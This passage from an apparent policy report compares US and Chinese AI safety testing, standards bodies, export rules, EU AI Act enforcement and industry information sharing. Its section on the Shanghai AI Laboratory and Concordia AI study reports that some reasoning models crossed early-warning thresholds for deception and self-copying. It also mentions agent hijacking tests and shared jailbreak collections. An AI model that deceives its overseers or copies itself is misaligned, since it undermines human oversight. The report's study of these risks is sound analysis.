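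| Measured by | Model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |

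None of these numbers is a definitive measure of the gap. Estimates for general ability range from about three months to eight, mostly because the testers chose different benchmarks and models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by people who run their own benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private may underrate those models, which would overstate the gap.

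The cyber results are more encouraging for a common standard. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, even though they mostly used different tasks, limits and scoring. This was only one model in one field, and the two organizations are close partners, but their agreement would have been unlikely if the scores depended mainly on who ran the test.

The gap also changes over time. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed American models had made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap across the field and named export controls as one cause. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and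 fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). These views are compatible because a few months is a long time in this industry and one release can change the order.

### Chinese tests of American models

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests that used the same procedure for Chinese and American models. The tests covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems.

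The framework behind these tests has two thresholds for each danger. If a model crosses the yellow line, which is an early warning, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use it. A model that crosses the red line poses an intolerable risk, and its developer should suspend development or release.

No model in the study, from any country, crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-copying and deception, although some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed it, and they wanted more detailed work before making a stronger claim. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the reassuring result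 for cyberattacks in particular is out of date.

Concordia AI has since begun to compare models regularly. Its first monitoring report, in November 2025, covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. The report combines a score for dangerous ability with a score for safeguards, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can be rated less risky than a weaker model with poor ones. CAISI reports ability and safeguards separately.

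The two sides test overlapping but different things:

| Subject | CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models | The Shanghai and Concordia study |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Ability and refusals | Ability |
| Biology and chemistry | Science questions, and refusals in biology | Signs of dangerous ability |
| Hijacking of agents | Yes | Not a separate subject |
| State narratives | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | No | Yes |
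| Deception, self-copying and collusion | No | Yes |
| Point at which development should stop | None | Red line |

The Chinese testers paid more attention to loss of control than most Chinese regulators do, and CAISI was carrying out an assignment about foreign competitors. The table therefore shows what these two bodies chose to test. It would look different if it compared Chinese regulators with the British institute.

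The thresholds are a bigger obstacle than the categories. CAISI ranks a Chinese model against American ones but does not say at what score a model would be too dangerous to release. In the United States, developers set such limits themselves, as they promised in Seoul. A shared standard could specify how to measure a danger and leave each government or developer to decide what to do about the result, just as two countries can measure blood alcohol the same way but set different limits for drivers.

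That solution fails for political content. CAISI marks a model down for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's account of events, while a Chinese developer risks trouble at home if its model doesn't repeat it. The two governments could agree on how often a model repeats that account and still want opposite results.

### What the joint exercises found

The Network's members have tested models together since late 2024, starting with the American, British and Singaporean exercise on Llama-3.1 405B. The three institutes tested the model's academic knowledge, whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given, and its abilities in several languages. They all used the same weights and questions, but found that small differences in method, and the way each institute had optimised the model to run, could noticeably change the results.

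In a second exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, testers from most of the member countries tested whether two open-weight models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Refusals varied with the language and the kind of harm. The testers also had trouble with grading, because they used another AI model to mark the answers and people did not always agree with its marks. A Chinese institute could contribute a great deal to this work and would have little reason to consider it sensitive.

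Later that year the members tested agents, looking at fraud, leaks of personal data and cyberattacks. They paid more attention to the method than to the scores, because an agent's success depends heavily on the tools and limits the tester gives it.

The closest thing to a joint test of a Chinese frontier model came in July 2026, but no Chinese institute took part. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model Moonshot had released a week earlier. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, though Kimi K3 finished the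 attack in one of ten runs.

The two institutes called this preliminary, partly because they could run only some of their tests. They based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error. They also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for that model, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points, and the institutes do not explain the change. The difference hardly matters when comparing GLM-5.2 with the leaders, which score above 70%, but it would determine whether the model could be released if a rule barred any model that scored more than 22%.

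### Who can test which models

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so outsiders see only its answers, through an interface that the developer can monitor, restrict or switch off. Since most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, American testers can learn far more about Chinese models than Chinese testers can about American ones.

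For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public cannot get these versions. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the tests on the public versions, it would probably record more refusals and a lower score, and it could not tell how much of the difference came from the safeguards. Chinese testers may struggle to access even the public versions, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

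For the safeguards tests, CAISI compared American models as the public uses them, with their separate filters, to Chinese models that it ran without added filters. The comparison fairly reflects what someone trying to misuse each model would face, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can leave out filters and even train away the refusals. However, it doesn't reliably show which company did more to make its model refuse. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service and warns that results there might differ.

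Testers do not always get early access to the weights of an open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and they said the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During those two weeks Z.ai decided who could examine the weights, much as an American developer does. The delay was sensible, since a company can't take weights back once people have copied them.

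The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The government therefore reviews open-weight models only after release, when it can no longer recall them.

China could reasonably object to a common standard that left this imbalance in place, because Chinese developers would have their models' weaknesses examined in public while American developers chose what to show and to whom. An American official might answer that Chinese companies chose to publish their weights and gained customers by doing so. Both points are right, but neither gives a Chinese institute a reason to believe American results it cannot repeat.

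### Do national tests serve national companies?

The suspicion is easy to understand. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement on NIST's website that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He described the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. CAISI had measured the models' prices as well as their popularity and security, although a safety regulator would not normally compare prices. NIST also counts advancing American leadership in AI among the purposes of its work.

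The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a similar position in November 2026, when it published a joint report on Chinese models warning of risks that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The warning may well be justified, since a hidden fault could appear only in rare conditions. It also means that a Chinese developer could pass every test and still not satisfy the committee.

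The Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng translated a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls on the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese AI release. In a note to the translation, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the editors argue that such talk of threats ultimately serves to lobby the US government to suppress China.

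CAISI's later results included some that favored Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It called the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and reported that known hijacking attacks had failed against it. The British institute, which has less of a stake in American sales, found a similar gap between American and Chinese models on cyber.

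Bias is probably more likely to enter through what the institutes choose to test and how politicians describe the results than through the scores. CAISI's reports on Chinese models use American models as the baseline, so readers learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. The same concern applies in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models and tests its competitors'. Developers everywhere have the strongest incentive to bias evaluations, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made it appear six months closer to the frontier.

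The tests can be useful even if their results are used in a biased way. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. A government that takes this middle course needs accurate measurements, and rigging the tests would make its own decisions worse.

### How rivals could check each other's results

Publishing methods is the easiest remedy. CAISI already describes its prompts, token limits, chips and scoring formula in some detail, and it reproduced some of the developers' own results to check that it had set up the models correctly. A Chinese institute could use this information to repeat the public part of the GLM-5.2 evaluation, but it would need the questions to repeat PortBench, one of the tests on which the Chinese models look weakest.

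Publishing every question would solve that problem but create a worse one, because models learn the answers to widely available tests. For that reason, Max Fenkell of the American company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests of their own. Tests for dangerous knowledge have to stay private in any case.

The two blocs could therefore share one set of public tests and each keep a secret set. Both would run the public tests on the same models under the same rules. If their scores matched, they would know that their equipment and methods agreed. Each would then run its own secret tests and publish the scores with a general description of what the tests covered. If a model did well on the public tests and badly on both secret sets, the most likely explanation would be that its developer had trained it for the public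 ones. If it did badly only on the rival bloc's secret set, people would examine that set more closely.

Secrecy could let an institute cheat by dropping the questions that its own country's models failed. CAISI partly addresses this by committing to a list of benchmarks in advance. An institute could go further and publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before the test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. After retiring the questions, it could release them, unless they were dangerous, so that the other side could check them against the code.

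Replication by a third country would help most where the two sides trust each other least. A third country can replicate evaluations of open-weight models without anyone's permission. Britain has in effect done this for GLM-5.2, but Beijing will not regard Britain as neutral. Singapore is a better candidate because its institute has worked with the Americans on Llama and with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. However, it may need an American licence for the chips that the largest models require.

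For closed models, the third country would need the developers' consent. OpenAI or Anthropic could let Singaporean testers use a version with fewer safeguards on the company's own servers, and allow them to publish scores but not methods of attack. China would still have to trust Singapore's results, though that is easier than trusting those of the US. The companies would want assurance that China received only the published scores, and they have no commercial reason to take the risk unless a government asks them to. One opportunity to ask would be talks between the US and China about how to test models before release.

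The common tests also have to be hard enough to be worth running. Rivals will find it easiest to agree on public mathematics and science questions because nobody considers them sensitive, but nearly every leading model now scores above 90% on them. Cyber tests distinguish between models much better. Both sides already run them, and at least one good benchmark is public, so a common set should probably start there.

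## Which technical standards and rules already apply in both blocs?

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in an international committee, and companies in both countries can follow them. These standards cover how an organisation manages AI but contain almost nothing about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a common rule on frontier models, because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. China's own safety rules share much of the EU's vocabulary but impose different duties.

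### A committee that includes both rivals

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards and share a committee on information technology, JTC 1. At a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 created an AI subcommittee, SC 42, and appointed an American, Wael Diab, as its chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). His term now runs to the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, according to ISO's page on the committee.

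Each country joins through its national standards body. The US member, ANSI, is a private organisation, while China's is a government agency. Participating members vote on drafts, and observers can comment on them. Early slides on the ITU's website list the United States, China and Russia among 22 participating members. By December 2020, ISO counted 31.

Experts from the member countries write the standards in working groups. In late 2024 a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, led one of these groups, whose projects include a standard on knowledge engineering. Russia has been less prominent. It was due to host a full meeting of SC 42 in St Petersburg in October 2021, but the meeting moved online because of the pandemic. JTC 1's November 2024 list of the committee's current and former officers includes no Russians.

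SC 42 tries to work by consensus. Under ISO and IEC rules, this means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity. A draft standard also has to pass a vote, in which at least two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. If all 31 participating members in 2020 had voted and no observers had, eight votes against (about 26%) would have blocked a draft. The United States or China would each have needed seven partners to do that, though the United States would probably have found them more easily.

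Open disputes seem to be rare. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists the resolutions from the October 2024 meeting in Versailles as unanimous unless otherwise noted. This is weak evidence that the rivals agree about AI, because members can drop disputed text before a vote and countries can decline to adopt a finished standard they dislike.

### How one standard reached both countries

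ISO/IEC 42001 is SC 42's standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its use of AI. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the proposed standard in Tokyo in October 2019. It approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and a project plan that October. Experts then wrote drafts, national bodies commented and voted on them, and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

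In 2024, China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as the national standard GB/T 45081. Companies in the United States adopt the standard voluntarily, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside auditor had certified the company under it. Chinese and American developers can therefore be certified as meeting the same requirements.

A certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the company largely decides which risks to look for. Two developers might both pass the audit even if only one of them tested whether its model helps people build biological weapons.

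SC 42's testing projects cover the robustness of neural networks, the performance of classification models, and whether people can control automated systems. But none of the projects that JTC 1 lists from the committee's meetings specifies how to test a frontier model for help with weapons, for cyberattacks or for deception. They also don't specify how many attempts a model should get or how hard testers should try to elicit its abilities.

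SC 42 is better suited to standardizing things that change slowly, such as definitions and the format of a test report, than to standardizing test questions. ISO/IEC 42001 took just over four years from the advisory group to publication, and in that time OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Test questions fixed at the start would have been useless by the end. A public standard also can't contain dangerous questions.

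It would also need to hear from the people who test frontier models. Organisations with liaison status can see SC 42's documents, and ISO's list of them includes the European Commission, the IEEE and MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The Network of safety institutes is not on the list. Liaison status might be an easy way for the Network to present its methods to Chinese experts without deciding whether China should be a member.

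The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also has liaison status. The United States, China and Russia are all members, and governments take the leading role there, whereas ANSI represents the United States in SC 42. The ITU's AI work deals mostly with networks, multimedia and ways to show where a video or image came from. This work is relevant to labelling AI-generated content, but the ITU has not become a place for testing frontier models.

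### Huawei and the IEEE

On 16 May 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Six days later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York that writes technical standards, told its members how to comply. Huawei employees could no longer edit IEEE journals or review papers for them.

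Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* reports that an email telling editors to exclude Huawei colleagues spread on Chinese social media, and that the IEEE confirmed the policy on 29 May. The next day, the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publishing arm, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

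According to SCMP, the IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the US government explained that export controls did not cover its publishing. Moura (2019) wrote in *A message from the IEEE President* that the IEEE had wanted to protect its volunteers from potentially significant penalties. The episode lasted eleven days and came from uncertainty about the law, as the US government had not asked the IEEE to remove Chinese reviewers.

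In its revised guidance, IEEE (2019) said that employees of listed companies could speak at public conferences, review papers and vote in leadership meetings. They could join technical email lists only if the lists were open or had a public archive. The IEEE advised its members to consult a lawyer about private conversations on technology.

### Why American companies left the room

Standards work took longer to recover because much of it happens before there is anything to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) describes four attempts to fix the problem.

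In May 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let American companies develop 5G standards alongside Huawei. In June 2020 it replaced this with a rule that let them release some low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates. But other listed companies also took part in standards bodies, and participants often did not know who employed whom. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

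The controls therefore drove out Americans more than Chinese. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that large listed companies, if excluded, might develop competing standards and keep the security flaws they found to themselves. The same could happen among rivals who need to warn each other about faulty AI systems.

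In September 2022 the department extended the permission to other listed companies, but only those listed under one section of the regulations. It had added more than 400 others under different provisions since the 2020 rule. In July 2024 it exempted the activity itself, regardless of how a company was listed.

The Bureau reasoned that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing low-level technology did. This is a strong official argument for sitting on a committee with a rival. But it depends on American leadership, so it gives less support to exchanges that would make both countries safer without giving the United States an advantage.

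### What the American permission covers now

The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security had in force on 17 August 2026 exempts technology and software from export controls if a release meets three conditions:

- The release is for a standards-related activity, which includes writing, revising, interpreting or applying a standard and checking whether products meet it.
- The technology or software is in a lightly controlled category, or is one of a few exceptions for encryption and spacecraft.
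- The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

The lightly controlled categories are items with no entry of their own on the control list and items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A general method for scoring a test would probably fall into one of these categories.

Zhipu was added to the Entity List six months after the 2024 rule. Its Federal Register entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). A release that meets the three conditions is not subject to the EAR, so it does not need that licence. Neither text mentions this case, but the Bureau wrote in 2024 that the exemption covers all the end users listed in that part of the regulations. An American engineer can therefore very probably explain a scoring method to a Zhipu engineer while they draft a public standard. The same reasoning should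 apply to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

The engineer could not use the same exemption to hand over the weights of an advanced closed model. The regulations contain a separate entry for certain model weights, with its own licence requirement. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry, but the entry was still in the text in August 2026. A confidential talk about how to break a model's safeguards would also fall outside the exemption if nobody planned to publish a standard, so the ordinary controls would apply to what the engineers said.

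The definition of a standard is broad, however, covering any document that provides rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use", whether or not a body such as ISO issues it. The Network's public guidance on testing might qualify. If so, its members could draft the next edition with a listed Chinese institute, provided they kept to lightly controlled technology. A cautious institute would want the Bureau to confirm this first. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains that doubts about unpublished information in meetings with listed companies led to these rules. Those doubts caused harm even without prosecutions.

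### Inclusion through the European market

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the EU can regulate Chinese and American developers without their governments' agreement. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* makes the same point to British companies, some of which assumed that leaving the EU had freed them from EU rules.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Their developers must prepare technical documents, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

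The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of parameters active at any moment and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A very capable but efficient model can therefore fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model.

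Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it if it poses systemic risk, as the news site Arab48 (2026) notes in its account of the Commission's guidance. This matters for China because most of its leading developers publish their weights. Developers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help developers show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, and its signatories assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

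| Developer | Position on the Code when the Commission published its first list, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused |
| Chinese developers | None on the list |

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate. OpenAI has since explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Meta and the Chinese developers have the same legal duties as everyone else, but must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

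A different EU code, on transparency about AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That figure does not measure how many developers accept the rules on dangerous models.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by fines. Its AI Office sent the first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

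Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external testing and how developers monitor models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named any. It is also unclear whether they had to answer questions about safety or only about copyright and training data. Arab48 links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security, while Mondaq links it to training data. A Chinese company that only listed its data sources would not yet have opened its safety work to a foreign regulator.

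The requests are not accusations of lawbreaking, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The unit responsible for this has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though a panel of 60 outside experts advises the Commission. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

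The EU can threaten developers that earn money from European customers with fines or the loss of those customers. The threat is much weaker for a developer that publishes its model weights and sells little in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained available to anyone.

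Market access also involves rivals only as companies that must follow the rules. Chinese developers answer the Commission's questions, but China has no vote on what those questions are, and the answers do not go to Beijing or Washington. This avoids the concern about what a rival government might learn from shared tests, but it does little to increase either government's confidence in the other's models unless the Commission publishes its findings.

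### China's rules beside Europe's

China revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Technical bodies drew up version 2.0 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that a system could escape human control. It proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and on what scale.

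Those concerns overlap considerably with the safety chapter of the EU's Code. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no threshold comparable to the EU's 10^25 operations. The red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are the closest Chinese counterpart to limits that would stop a release, but no developer has to follow them.

China's binding rules for developers focus on content. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must generally pass a security assessment and register. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued technical requirements that list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". They call for a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

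The same words can therefore refer to quite different work:

| Term | Under the EU Act and Code | Under Chinese rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test | Developers of models with systemic risk look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Providers of public services sample a model's answers for banned or harmful content |
| Loss of control | Signatories of the safety chapter must assess it and decide what risk is acceptable | The framework recommends precautions |
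| Serious incident | A model contributes to death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights or major damage to infrastructure | General cybersecurity rules grade an incident by its damage, including attacks that spread illegal content |
| Labelling | Visible labels and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Much the same |

Chinese and EU rules overlap most clearly on labelling AI-generated content. China has required both visible labels and labels in file metadata since September 2025. The EU's requirement took effect in August 2026, with a few more months for some systems already on the market. A company could probably build one labelling system and adapt it for both markets.

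The word "safety" causes more trouble because Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and officials apply it to political stability as well as to accidents. When a Chinese company reports that its model passed a safety assessment, a European regulator may learn only that the model refuses to discuss certain subjects. The reverse misunderstanding is also possible, because a model could satisfy the EU's rules on dangerous abilities and still fail China's rules on content.

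China's rules on generative AI also apply to foreign services offered to the public in mainland China. In practice they don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which offer no services there. The EU is therefore the only one of the three large markets where the same binding rules for frontier models apply to leading American and Chinese developers.

SC 42 could help with the vocabulary by adding terms for tests and incidents to ISO/IEC 22989, its standard for AI terms, which it asked ISO and IEC in 2023 to make available free. The added terms would let readers in China and Europe see which dangers a developer had tested for, without obliging China to test for the same dangers as Europe.

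## What may companies in rival blocs tell each other?

American and Chinese companies may tell each other anything they are willing to publish, and they can usually warn each other about an attack or a fault. Confidential technical detail is much harder to share, because both governments restrict it. Companies in both countries have made similar safety promises, but they have no known channel for private warnings. If they set one up, each would have to assume the other's government might read the messages.

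### What the companies have signed

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul alongside its American competitors. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, signatories agree to assess a model's risks at every stage of its life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they will stay within them, and keep investing in tests. The commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also gave them until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

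The commitments are vaguer about sharing: signatories agreed to work towards it but did not say with whom. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they are supposed to give it to "trusted actors", which include their home governments. Zhipu could therefore tell Beijing about a dangerous ability, and OpenAI could tell Washington, and both would have met their commitments without telling each other.

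Chinese signatories have been slow to publish frameworks. In late 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The closest Chinese equivalent is the framework with yellow and red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, but neither signed in Seoul.

Zhipu also joined DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 13 others in signing the commitments that an industry alliance in China organised in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and computer systems, tell the public about their safety practices and do research on frontier risks. These promises follow the Seoul text, except that they did not agree to set thresholds or to stop work on a model that crossed one.

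An American developer and Zhipu would therefore have made much the same promises. If they wanted to exchange information, though, neither text would give them a contact point, a confidentiality rule or a list of things to report.

### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers do have a channel with those features in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit through which they share information. The forum lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. No Chinese developer is known to belong.

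The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to corrupt the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe who is responsible and how they got in.
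- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on questions about biology or hacking that either a student or an attacker might ask. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. It describes these protections only in general terms and gives no example of an accident that a shared warning prevented, so outsiders have little way to check the benefits.

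The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Several Chinese developers have models advanced enough to qualify. But they would want to know where their information would go, and the forum also encourages its members to talk to governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily brief officials on a new ability or early results from its own testers. A Chinese company that told the forum about a weakness in its model would have to expect that US officials might hear of it.

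The American members would have the same worry about Beijing, and they would also worry about the company itself. If they shared a list of accounts that had been attacking their models, and the new member or one of its partners ran some of those accounts, it would learn which ones to abandon. It would be better to start by sharing information about flaws in open-source software that everyone uses.

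### Distillation and customer bans

That worry comes mostly from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September the US authorities accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

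*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. The documents show that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common in China and that researchers often describe it openly. They are weaker evidence for the more serious accusation that companies secretly collect answers on a huge scale. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

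American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. That month Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale theft "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. American companies would also like that line drawn, so this may be one of the few commercial disputes companies on both sides could usefully discuss.

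In a related dispute, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 over the alleged theft of secrets about Google's AI technology, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). China's commerce ministry denied the theft and said Chinese companies had progressed through their own research. A week later it published draft rules that would let it punish foreign entities for taking Chinese trade secrets, for example by barring them from investing in China or trading with it.

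A private warning can be risky to receive as well as to send. A company that learned how a rival's safeguards worked, and later released something similar, could be accused of theft in either country. The recipient would want a written record of what it received and how it was allowed to use the information.

American developers also screen customers by who owns them. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by companies from China and other countries where it offers no service, wherever the subsidiaries are based. The main reasons it gave were that Chinese law can force a company to hand over data and that subsidiaries can be used to distill its models. The ban does not stop a Chinese company from reporting a fault to Anthropic, but the company is less likely to find one in a model it is not allowed to use.

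In June 2026 a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. A restriction based on nationality is much broader than one based on ownership, since it can exclude a researcher from an allied country or an employee in California with a foreign passport. It resembles a long-standing American export rule that treats explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

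### What American export law restricts

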